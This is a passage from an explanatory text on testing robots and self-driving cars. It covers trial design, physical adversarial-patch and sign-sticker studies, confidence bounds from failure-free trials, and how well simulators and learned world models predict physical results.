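3. **Randomise the order.** If all the dry runs take place in the morning and all the wet ones in the afternoon, the light changes along with the surface.
4. **Verify every reset.** Compare the live camera view with a saved picture of the starting position, and move the objects until the two match.
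5. **Repeat each condition.** A single run can't distinguish a reliable success from a lucky one.
6. **Define stop conditions.** Decide when a supervisor must end a run, such as when the robot comes within half a metre of the dummy, and when a change in light or a damaged part must end the session. A run that the supervisor stops to prevent a collision counts as a failure.

In the laboratory, testers can change one condition at a time. Three distances, five light levels and seven angles make 105 combinations, or 315 runs if each is tested three times. That many runs is practical for single pictures but slow for a moving robot. Indoor lamps are also a poor substitute for the sun. A well-lit office has about 500 lux (the unit of illumination), while an open space on a sunny afternoon can have 50 times as much.

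On a closed track, the whole robot drives towards a dummy or a sign. Each run should begin farther away than the detector normally finds the target, so that the run includes every chance to detect it. Testers start at low speed and go faster only after the robot has stopped reliably at the current speed. They also wet the surface themselves, because they can't count on rain.

In the field, testers can't control the weather or the pedestrians, so they choose routes and times that cover the operating conditions. They might set a minimum number of hours at dusk, in light rain and outside a school. If no rain falls during the trial, the claim that the robot can operate in light rain remains untested. A supervisor walks beside the robot and logs every intervention. Passers-by haven't agreed to take part, so the trial needs visible notices, a low speed limit and rules for storing video.

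### Resets and drift in robot trials

Even a laboratory can change without anyone noticing. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots with physical trials, cites an earlier study in which a control program succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but in 0 of 8 from identical starting conditions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. If its true success rate had still been 65%, it would have failed eight times in a row with probability 0.35⁸, or about 1 in 4,400, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.

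A team that tests the old software in March and the new software in April may be measuring a change in the room rather than in the software. *Mulligan* avoids this by alternating between programs within one session. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a stricter method. For each starting position, the team runs all the programs in random order before moving to the next position, so changes in light, wear and attention affect all the programs about equally. The operator isn't told which program is running, because knowing could bias how they place the objects and judge the outcome.

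*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares ways of choosing the starting positions. If testers draw them at random for each program, one program may get more of the difficult ones. Using the same list for every program avoids this and allows a paired comparison.

Suppose two versions of the robot's software each attempt the same 50 starts, and version A succeeds in 41 and version B in 33. The starts where both succeed or both fail don't show which version is better, so an exact McNemar test uses only the others. If A alone succeeded in nine starts and B alone in one, the test gives a *p*-value of 0.02, meaning that equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. If A alone succeeded in 16 and B alone in eight, the totals are the same but the *p*-value is 0.15, which is weak evidence that A is better.

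*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) reports that teams can typically run only about 10 to 60 physical trials per setting, because people have to reset the scene between trials and large control programs are slow to run. The paper introduces a method for stopping early once there is enough evidence. Testers who improvise their own rule, checking after every trial and stopping as soon as one program looks better, will often choose a winner by chance. The method sets a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated checks.

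Testers can also save effort by not resetting the scene between attempts. In *ScaleEvals* (2026), a robot continues from wherever its last attempt left the objects, and acrylic barriers keep them within reach. Each of five control programs gets the same initial scene and the same amount of time. However, the attempts are no longer independent, since a program that knocks a cup into a corner makes its own next task harder. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of industrial robot tasks without resets, recommends treating each complete run as one observation or allowing for this dependence in the analysis. Forty tasks in two long runs may therefore provide little more evidence than two trials.

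A success rate alone also gives little information about what went wrong. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the experimental conditions, several measures of performance, a statistical analysis and how the robot failed. Many papers omit even basic details, and only 70 of the 113 papers on robot hands in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* state how many real trials their main result is based on.

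### What changes when testers print an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker places on an object or a person to make a module fail. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared defences against patches that hide people from a detector. For the physical tests, they used 30 patches and captured 540 frames with a phone, varying the distance (3, 6 and 9 metres), the light (five levels) and the angle (from −90° to 90°). They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the people and draws few false boxes.

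The patches became less effective with distance. According to the paper's text, average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres, although the shortest distance in its list of conditions is 3 metres. Brighter light also weakened the patches. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30° of straight ahead, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles. A robot driving towards a person has this frontal view, so an average over all angles would overstate how well the defences would work in use.

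The study has 18 frames per patch on average, while the distances and light levels alone make 15 combinations. That is enough frames to show broad trends, but not how a particular patch behaves at a particular distance, angle and light level.

The physical test also exposed a fault in a defence called PAD, which removes suspected patches from a picture before the picture reaches the detector. When Zheng and colleagues added patches to stored pictures, average precision was 30.7% without a defence and 76.1% with PAD, close to the 76.5% achieved by the best of the nine defences. On the phone frames, many of the other defences did better than PAD, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them too. Defences that did well digitally generally did well physically, so the digital test was useful for screening them, but it showed little sign of PAD's fault. Such a fault could affect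 the delivery robot even if nobody attacked it, so testers should also try a defence on people without patches.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, criticise the common practice of pasting a patch into a picture and then rotating or shrinking it with software, because a pasted patch can remain clear at angles where a real one would look narrow and distorted. To measure the difference, they attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures per object. For each picture, they computed two substitutes from the same camera position, one with a pasted patch and one with the patch built into a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The table shows how often an image classifier gave the wrong label the attack was meant to produce.

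| Distance | Angle from straight ahead | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Patch in 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Overall, the pasted patch overestimated the attack's success rate by only about six points. At close range and steep angles, however, nearly all the successes it predicted did not occur with the printed patch. At three metres or more, it underestimated the attack. The printed patch still succeeded in 67% of pictures taken at steep angles from one to three metres away.

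Yuan and Zhang's own method was much more accurate up to three metres. Beyond that, it overestimated the attack's effect by 15 to 17 points, which was worse than simple pasting. The method's overall figure is within one point of the physical result partly because errors in different conditions cancel out. Yuan and Zhang therefore limit their later analysis to shorter distances. The delivery robot needs to detect people up to ten metres away, so its testers would still have to photograph printed patches at long range.

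Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, point out that manufacturing, light and distance usually weaken an adversarial pattern. They conclude that digital attacks are harder to defend against than physical ones. But real conditions can also weaken the defence, as they did with PAD, so a defence that passes a digital test still needs a physical one.

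Zhang and colleagues' physical evidence comes from videos that other researchers had recorded. Replaying them tests the defence on real clothes in real light, but those clothes were not designed to defeat it. The choice of attack matters a great deal. In a digital test of the defence alone, average precision was 72% against one attack designed to defeat it and 59% against another. A convincing physical test would therefore need newly printed patterns designed to defeat the defence.

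### Published attacks on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues followed much of the procedure above in their tests of commercial cars, in which stickers hid signs in only 2 of 30 combinations. They drove on the roof of a parking structure with no other vehicles or people present, between 1 and 4 p.m. on sunny days, and used a light meter to keep the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect even an ordinary one. In the control runs, every car recognised the ordinary signs three times out of three, so the stickers probably caused any failure.

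The original teams had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the three attacks. Their versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on the publicly available networks, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the low success rate on cars.

Wang and colleagues tried each combination three times. The two successful combinations, both against the Stop sign and in the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never did. They write that they can't calculate statistical significance for individual combinations because the results did not vary. But an exact calculation is possible, and it shows that three failures don't rule out an attack that works more than half the time. An attack that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row, because 0.37³ is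 about 0.05.

They also tested the cars' memory directly. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars retained the sign in memory after a minute. The fourth did not, yet all six attacks tried on it failed. The only car that the attacks fooled did have a memory. Memory may therefore explain some of the failed attacks, but not all of them.

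The tests may also understate the danger on the road. The parking structure's speed limit was 5 miles per hour. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed and about three seconds at 35 miles per hour, so the cars in the tests had many more chances to detect each sign.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes all the cars sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands. Other models from the same brand may use different cameras or software.

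### Who and what the tests represent

The results of tests that involve people may also depend on who takes part. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) examined seven papers on hats, glasses, clothing and patches meant to hide people from detectors or facial recognition. Six of the papers had 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10 participants, and the seventh did not report the number. Only three papers reported any of the participants' ages, genders or races, and many of the participants were the researchers themselves or their friends and colleagues.

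Glasses may work differently on different faces, and a printed shirt hangs differently on tall and short people. With so few participants, nobody can tell whether such differences matter. Albert and colleagues are concerned partly because activists have asked some of them about using these attacks in dangerous situations. Someone who relies on a shirt tested on one person could be identified and arrested.

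One person is enough to show that an attack can work, so small samples are acceptable if that is all a paper claims. They can't show that an attack, a defence or a detector works reliably across a population. Suppose a detector finds all ten people in a test. Even if those ten were a random sample of the public, the detector could still fail for up to 26% of people, at the 95% confidence level, however many pictures testers took of each person. With five people the figure is 45%. Ten colleagues from one laboratory are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

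None of the seven papers discussed consent or formal ethical approval. Only one discussed possible harm. Its team pointed infrared lights at a person's face and kept the number of volunteers low because of possible medical risks. Albert and colleagues recommend including people of different heights, weights, body shapes and abilities, especially those from groups that are disproportionately surveilled. They also acknowledge that better testing could produce better attacks, which people could use to evade law enforcement.

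The criticism still applies to recent work. In describing their physical test, Zheng and colleagues list the patches, distances, angles and light levels, but not the number of people in the pictures. Tests with objects have the same problem. Yuan and Zhang took more than 2,000 pictures, but of only seven objects, so their results are much stronger evidence about camera positions than about objects in general.

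For the delivery robot, a representative group would include children, wheelchair users, people with pushchairs or walking frames, and people with different skin tones in light and dark clothing. Volunteers can stand or walk at a safe distance while the detector runs and the motors are off. They should know what the test involves, and be free to leave and to have their pictures deleted. Any dummy that replaces them in more dangerous runs must look enough like a person for the detector to classify it as one.

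### How much a series of clean trials shows

Suppose that the robot completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, testers set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all *n* trials without failing.

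| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first two rows cover the usual range for physical robot trials. Even 300 failure-free approaches to a dummy show only that the robot fails in fewer than about 1% of such approaches. If the robot meets 200 people a day, a 1% failure rate would mean two failures a day. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 approaches, testers would need 30,000 failure-free trials, or 1,500 hours at three minutes each, so they try to replace some physical trials with simulated ones.

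A single failure raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 300 trials gives 1.6%. If engineers change the software to fix the fault, testers shouldn't delete the failure and keep the other 299 trials, because those trials tested the old version and the fix may have introduced a new fault.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble deployment. Suppose testers run 30 trials a day for ten days. If the robot's failures come from something that lasts all day, such as a badly mounted camera, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than ten independent trials would. The upper bound then rises from 1% of trials to 26% of days. Spreading the trials over more days, robots and places provides more evidence than adding trials on the same day.

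Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse, the fleet would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

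The calculation uses one constant death rate for the fleet, but developers change the software many times in 12 years, so miles driven with early versions may provide little evidence about later ones.

Testing claims about more frequent events takes much less driving. For an event 100 times as common as a death, 2.75 million miles without that event would support the corresponding claim. Developers can therefore learn about minor collisions far sooner than about deaths, but they need separate evidence that a car with fewer minor collisions also causes fewer deaths.

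## How well simulated results predict physical ones

A simulated trial can stand in for a physical one only if the two tend to end the same way. Researchers check this with paired tests, which put a system in the same situation in both environments. In vehicle studies, they compare individual outcomes, such as whether the car left the road. In most studies of robot arms, they compare success rates and check whether the program that does best in simulation also does best physically.

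### A small car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16-scale car around an indoor track and a simulated copy of the car around a model of that track. They matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real one. Three steering network designs (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) each completed 50 undisturbed laps in both environments without leaving the track.

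The researchers then disturbed the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 types of corruption at five severities, and an adversarial pattern that pushes the steering to one side. This gave 642 one-lap runs, or 321 pairs. A run failed if the car left the track, and the failure was unrecovered if the car didn't get back. Adding up the results for the three networks gives these totals:

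| Disturbance | Pairs | Simulated failures (unrecovered) | Physical failures (unrecovered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 (39) | 43 (41) |
| Blur | 75 | 54 (36) | 62 (57) |
| Weather | 60 | 56 (50) | 53 (49) |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 (21) | 38 (36) |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 (6) | 10 (8) |
| All corruptions | 285 | 197 (152) | 206 (191) |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 32 (28) | 22 (22) |

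The total numbers of failures under corruption were similar, at 197 and 206. But there were more unrecovered failures on the real track (191) than in simulation (152), mostly because of blur and changes in brightness. The adversarial pattern caused fewer failures in physical tests than in simulation. Chauffeur failed in eight of its 12 simulated attacks and in none of the physical ones.

Individual tests can also have different results in simulation and in the physical environment even when the total numbers of failures are similar. Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed in the physical environment. About 16 other tests failed only in simulation, so the totals stayed close. Stocco and colleagues also gave each run a severity score, based on whether the car recovered and how early it left the track. Of the 285 corruption pairs, 165 had the same score in both environments, 76 had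 a worse score in the physical environment and 44 had a worse score in simulation.

On undisturbed laps, the distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulated and physical environments, but the car's position in the lane did, and the physical car followed a less smooth path. Comparing only steering angles would therefore have overstated the simulator's accuracy. The physical car had no position sensor, so Stocco and colleagues estimated its position from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide.

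It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the simulator. Stocco and colleagues trained a separate network for each environment, so the two results in each pair come from different networks as well as different environments. Each pair also includes only one lap per environment, and some laps would have ended differently if repeated.

Software added the disturbances to the camera images in both environments, so a physical run in "fog" had a real motor and real delays but used images of a clear room with computed fog. The results therefore don't show how well a simulator reproduces real fog.

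Stocco and colleagues conclude that testers can reliably test adversarial attacks in simulation alone, because no attack was more severe on the real track than in simulation. The evidence is weak. DAVE-2 already had the worst possible score in every simulated attack, so it could not have done worse on the real track. Only four simulated attacks failed to drive a car off the track, so physical tests could have revealed a crash that simulation missed in only those four cases.

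### Precision, recall and how often tests fail

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) avoided one of these problems by using the same network in both environments. The network steers a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot, along a track marked with coloured tape. A search program generated 600 perturbations, each made of up to ten circular patches of noise in the camera image. The researchers chose 60 for physical testing, 30 that had made the simulated robot leave the track and 30 that had not.

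They ran each perturbation twice in simulation and once physically, then compared each simulated run with the physical one:

| | Failed physically | Passed physically |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 58 | 3 (false alarms) |
| Passed in simulation | 28 (misses) | 31 |

*Precision* is the share of simulated failures that also occur physically, and *recall* is the share of physical failures that the simulation also showed:

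precision = 58 ÷ (58 + 3) = 0.95

recall = 58 ÷ (58 + 28) = 0.67.

A simulated failure was strong evidence of a physical failure, but a simulated pass was very weak evidence of a physical pass, because 28 of the 59 simulated passes (47%) failed in physical tests.

The 120 comparisons provide less evidence than 120 independent ones would, because the two simulated runs of each perturbation are compared with the same physical result. There are only 60 physical outcomes, 43 of them failures. The simulator was also slightly inconsistent. At least one perturbation must have failed in one simulated run and passed in the other, because the total of 61 simulated failures is odd.

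The high precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of tests that fail physically, which was 72% in the study. Suppose testers use the same simulator on 1,000 milder tests, of which 5% would fail physically. With a recall of 0.67, the simulator would detect 34 of the 50 physical failures. In the study, the simulation failed in 3 of the 34 comparisons where the physical test passed, or 8.8%. At that rate, 84 of the 950 tests that would pass physically would fail in simulation. Only 34 of the 118 simulated failures would also occur physically, so the precision would be 0.29.

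| Tests that fail physically | Precision | Simulated passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (the study) | 0.95 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.4% |

The simulation misses a third of the physical failures in every row. The figures in the last column are low at low base rates mainly because there are few failures to miss. At a base rate of 5%, a simulated pass reduces the chance of a physical failure from 5% to 1.8%.

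The table treats recall and the false-alarm rate as constant, but both may change because they depend on how the tests were selected. The researchers chose equal numbers of simulated failures and passes, although about 70% of the generated perturbations typically failed in simulation. If the 60 tests are otherwise typical, reweighting them to match that share raises recall to about 0.82 and the false-alarm rate to about 18%. Milder tests may also produce more borderline cases, in which small differences between the environments determine the result.

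The tracks' different shapes are another reason for caution. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was a U-shaped loop with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes on purpose, to see whether their perturbations worked on more than one layout. But a robot has less room to recover on a tight track, so some of the 28 misses may be due to the track's shape rather than the simulator's quality.

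For the small car, the counts under corruption imply a precision of about 0.92 and a recall of about 0.88, again with a base rate of 72%. Always predicting failure would have given a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 1, so neither figure means much without the base rate. Reports should give all four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) so that readers can calculate all three figures.

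### A full-size car on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. In about 2% of 1,294 simulated versions of this scenario, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which the researchers counted as unsafe.

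They then repeated seven versions on a track with a pedestrian dummy. Two (F1 and F2) had been unsafe in simulation. Three (M1 to M3) had been safe, but with settings close to those of unsafe runs. The other two (S1 and S2) had been safe with settings far from those of unsafe runs.

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
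| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Five of the eight track runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other tests, 14 were safe. The simulation was clearly useful for finding dangerous situations, since randomly chosen tests would rarely have found any if only 2% of track runs were unsafe too. But with only eight runs, the true share of unsafe runs for F1 and F2 could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, even if the runs were independent.

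The exception among the safe tests was a run of M3, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulated distance was the second largest of the seven, so it did not suggest a risk. A better sign of risk was that slightly different settings had produced unsafe runs. Testers should therefore look at the results of scenarios with similar settings as well as the margin in the scenario itself.

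Some of the variation came from the track equipment. The dummy's platform could not start by itself at the right moment, so an operator watched a timer and started it by hand. To separate this effect from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues measured when the dummy actually moved in four track runs, then simulated each run five more times with those timings.

The remaining difference was large. At the worst point, the car's simulated and real paths differed by about 5 to 11 on a scale that counts metres and seconds equally, while the five repeated simulations differed from one another by only about 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

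A simulated run and a track run can also end the same way for different reasons. Fremont and colleagues attributed one of the six unsafe track runs to perception, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's movement, and four to planning. They give no such breakdown for the simulated runs. If the simulated car failed F1 because of its planner, but the real car had not detected the dummy it hit, fixing only the planner would leave the perception fault in the real car.

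### Whether simulators rank control programs correctly

A developer who has five control programs for a robot arm may only need to know which is best. The simulator can then be wrong about every success rate, as long as it ranks the programs correctly. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments, for this purpose. They tested programs trained on real robots and found a strong correlation between simulated and physical success over about 1,500 trials.

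The usual measure is Pearson's *r*, which is 1 when simulated and physical success rates lie on a rising straight line. Li and colleagues point out that a simulator can rank every program correctly and still have a low *r* if the relationship is curved. They also note that chance differences in the physical trials can change *r* greatly if all the programs are about equally good. Spearman's correlation avoids the first problem by using only the ranks, but it treats a trivial ranking mistake like a serious one.

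Li and colleagues therefore introduced the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. For each program, testers find all the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it. They take the largest difference in physical success among those pairs, or zero if there are none, and average the results over all programs:

MMRV = (1/*N*) × the sum over *i* of max |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|, where the maximum is taken over every program *j* ranked in the wrong order relative to *i*.

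Here *R* is a program's physical success rate and *N* is the number of programs. Lower is better. In this invented example, simulator X puts B and C in the wrong order, and simulator Y does the same with C and D:

| Program | Physical success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 55% | 50% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 40% |

Spearman's correlation is 0.8 for both simulators. But X misranks B and C, which differ by only five points physically, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.025. Y misranks C and D, which differ by 35 points, so its MMRV is 0.175. A developer who used Y to choose between C and D would pick the one that performs much worse physically.

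Later studies report high correlations. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and physical results in six scenes, with tasks such as stacking blocks and putting tape in a container. The average *r* was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports an *r* of 0.96 between its simulated results for picking up objects and the results of 752 physical tasks from a separate benchmark. The correlations for opening and closing things were positive but less certain, because there were fewer physical trials.

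These figures usually depend on only a few programs. With five programs, an *r* of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.99. The six scenes together provide more evidence, but no single scene provides much. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulated results physically on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two programs succeeded in both environments and one failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but with only three programs it could easily be due to chance.

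Pooling results from several tasks provides more data points for a correlation, but can make a simulator look better than it is. Suppose programs A and B succeed physically 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 30% and 20% on a hard one. In simulation, the rates are 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 20% and 30% on the hard one. Over the four points, *r* is 0.95, although the simulator ranks the programs in the wrong order on both tasks. The correlation is high only because the hard task is harder in both environments. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task to calculate its correlations, but also reports MMRV, which it uses to detect ranking errors within each task.

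As with computed corruptions, a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best program is good enough. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on surgical robots, checks whether a simulator overestimates success overall by using the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus physical success rates. If a simulator overestimates every program's success rate by 20 percentage points, *r* is 1 and MMRV is 0, but the mean bias error is +20 points.

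Simulation can also rank programs correctly by task success but incorrectly by safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three control programs in four matched settings, giving 12 pairs of results. Simulated and physical rates had a correlation of 0.91 for completing the task, but only 0.09 for breaking a safety rule. In six cases, one program broke more rules than another in simulation, but it also broke more in the physical tests in only two of them.

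Twelve pairs are too few to show that simulators can't predict safety violations. In both environments, one program knocked an object over before opening a drawer, so some of the behaviour did carry over. But the result shows that a high correlation for task success can't support a safety claim. Ranking programs by safety requires paired tests that measure safety violations directly.

### Judging perception, dynamics and timing separately

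A simulator can be accurate in one respect and crude in another, so testers should check separately how well it reproduces what the sensors detect, how the machine and objects move, and how long everything takes.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts on testing self-driving cars, from nine companies in six countries. The experts also judged a simulator's fidelity by the purpose of the test. Several considered perception especially difficult, because light, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive to reproduce and because perception errors affect planning and control. These opinions fit the paired studies, but they are not measurements, and seven of the nine experts were existing contacts of the researchers.

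Jain and colleagues tried to separate the effects of perception and movement by simulating one at a time. First, they gave the control program real camera images but made the real arm follow the movements of a simulated one, and performance did not fall. Then they moved the real arm, copied its position into the simulator, and gave the program simulated images. Performance fell by about 25% over three tasks. They concluded that most of the gap between simulated and physical results came from the images.

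The experiment is a good model for other testers, but its conclusion is less certain than it looks. In the first part, only the arm's movement was simulated, and the arm still touched real objects with real friction. In the second, the objects were simulated too, so some of the 25% may have come from poorly simulated contact. The experiment also used only one control program, whose commands specified positions. Jain and colleagues had chosen position commands because errors build up faster when commands specify speeds.

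To check a simulator for the delivery robot, testers could measure each part as follows:

- **Perception.** Photograph 200 scenes with the robot's camera, reproduce them in the simulator from the same positions, and run the detector on both sets. What matters is whether the detector finds and misses the same people, since pictures that look alike to a person may not have the same effect on a network.
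- **Dynamics.** Record the motor commands from a physical run, replay them in the simulator, and compare the two paths. Li and colleagues did this with robot arms, then adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until the paths agreed. The delivery robot's testers would need separate recordings for dry, wet and sloping pavements.
- **Timing.** Measure the delay between image and motor command on the robot's own computer under full load, including the slowest cases, and put the same delays into the simulator.

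Even a small timing error can change a result. If the simulator assumes a delay of 0.2 seconds but the robot's computer needs 0.4 seconds when hot, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres farther before braking than it did in simulation. A robot that stopped 1.2 metres from a pedestrian in simulation would therefore stop 0.9 metres away in reality, breaking the one-metre requirement even if the simulated images and brakes are perfect.

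Delays can also appear late in development. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees said that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. Fremont and colleagues list different computing hardware among the possible causes of the gap between their simulated and physical results, along with starting positions, vehicle movement and sensor data. If conversion changes the network's behavior, testers need to repeat the simulated tests with the converted version.

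Good results on all three checks are not enough, because errors can combine. For example, a slightly late command may matter only on a wet slope when the robot also detects the pedestrian late. Testers therefore also need some paired runs of the whole robot, repeated often enough in each environment to distinguish a real gap from ordinary variation.

### When two simulators disagree

Running the same tests in two simulators costs much less than repeating them physically. Borg and colleagues, cited by Stocco and colleagues, found low agreement between two driving simulators. Their study had no physical car, so it couldn't show which simulator was right, but the two simulators can't both be reliable if they often disagree on the same test.

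Simulated benchmarks can also differ greatly in how well they separate the same programs. Jain and colleagues tested their control programs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, after training them further on its data. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance in physical tests ranged from poor to good. The LIBERO scores were too close to rank the programs reliably, whereas Jain and colleagues' own simulator separated them well. The tasks also differed, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator.

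Stocco and colleagues suggest using several digital twins with different strengths. If two simulators each had the LeoRover study's recall of 0.67 and false-alarm rate of 8.8%, and their errors were independent, both would miss a failure 11% of the time (0.33 × 0.33). Counting a failure in either simulator would then raise recall to 0.89 and the false-alarm rate to about 17%.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the simulators err independently. If neither simulator models glare, both will miss the failures that glare causes, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Two simulators that share a physics engine or a library of pedestrians are also likely to share its mistakes. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. It means that at least one simulator is wrong about that scenario, which makes the scenario a good one to test physically.

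### Neural rendering and learned world models

Two newer techniques reduce the work of building a simulator by hand. *Neural rendering* reconstructs the appearance of a real place from photographs or video, so that software can draw it from new positions. A *learned world model* is a neural network that predicts the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's action, so it replaces the physics calculations as well as the graphics.

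Jain and colleagues copied physical scenes into simulation using Gaussian splatting, a form of neural rendering that represents a scene as a very large number of small, coloured, partly transparent discs. A person films the scene for two to five minutes, and software adjusts the discs until the rendered pictures match the footage. The software then extracts solid surfaces from the discs, and an ordinary physics simulator uses those surfaces to calculate movement and contact. Building a new test scene took less than an hour, including less than 20 minutes of human work.

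The realistic pictures helped, but the agreement with physical results was still too weak to rank the control programs. Jain and colleagues then trained each program briefly on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The roughly 350 simulated demonstrations came from scenes and tasks that were not in the test. After that, even simulators with cruder graphics ranked the programs fairly well, although Gaussian splatting still gave the best agreement. Too much of this training made the agreement worse.

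This extra training is reasonable for comparing programs, but it's a problem for anyone approving a particular one, because the program tested in simulation is no longer the one that will run on the robot. If the training removes a weakness, the simulated test will miss it, and if it adds one, the test will show a weakness that the robot's program doesn't have. To support a safety claim, testers would have to deploy the retrained version or show through physical tests that the two versions behave alike.

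More realistic images also don't make the simulated physics more accurate. Jain and colleagues mostly used default contact settings, let users estimate the mass of objects, and excluded soft objects and complicated contact from their claims. Song and colleagues' interviewees said that Gaussian splatting still handles materials, reflections and objects that change shape poorly. A reconstructed street could greatly improve tests of whether the delivery robot's detector finds people against a real background, but it would not show how far the robot slides on wet leaves.

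Learned world models are trained on recordings, so they could in principle reproduce things that are hard to write as equations, such as how a rope bends. The evidence so far is mixed. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared four types of control program on four tasks, including threading a rope along a route and sweeping a pile of objects, and found strong positive correlations between simulated and physical results from the same starting positions. Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an open-source world model, on more varied scenes. The model often generated impossible events when the robot touched an object, which made the runs hard to score, and the resulting ranking had an MMRV of 0.22.

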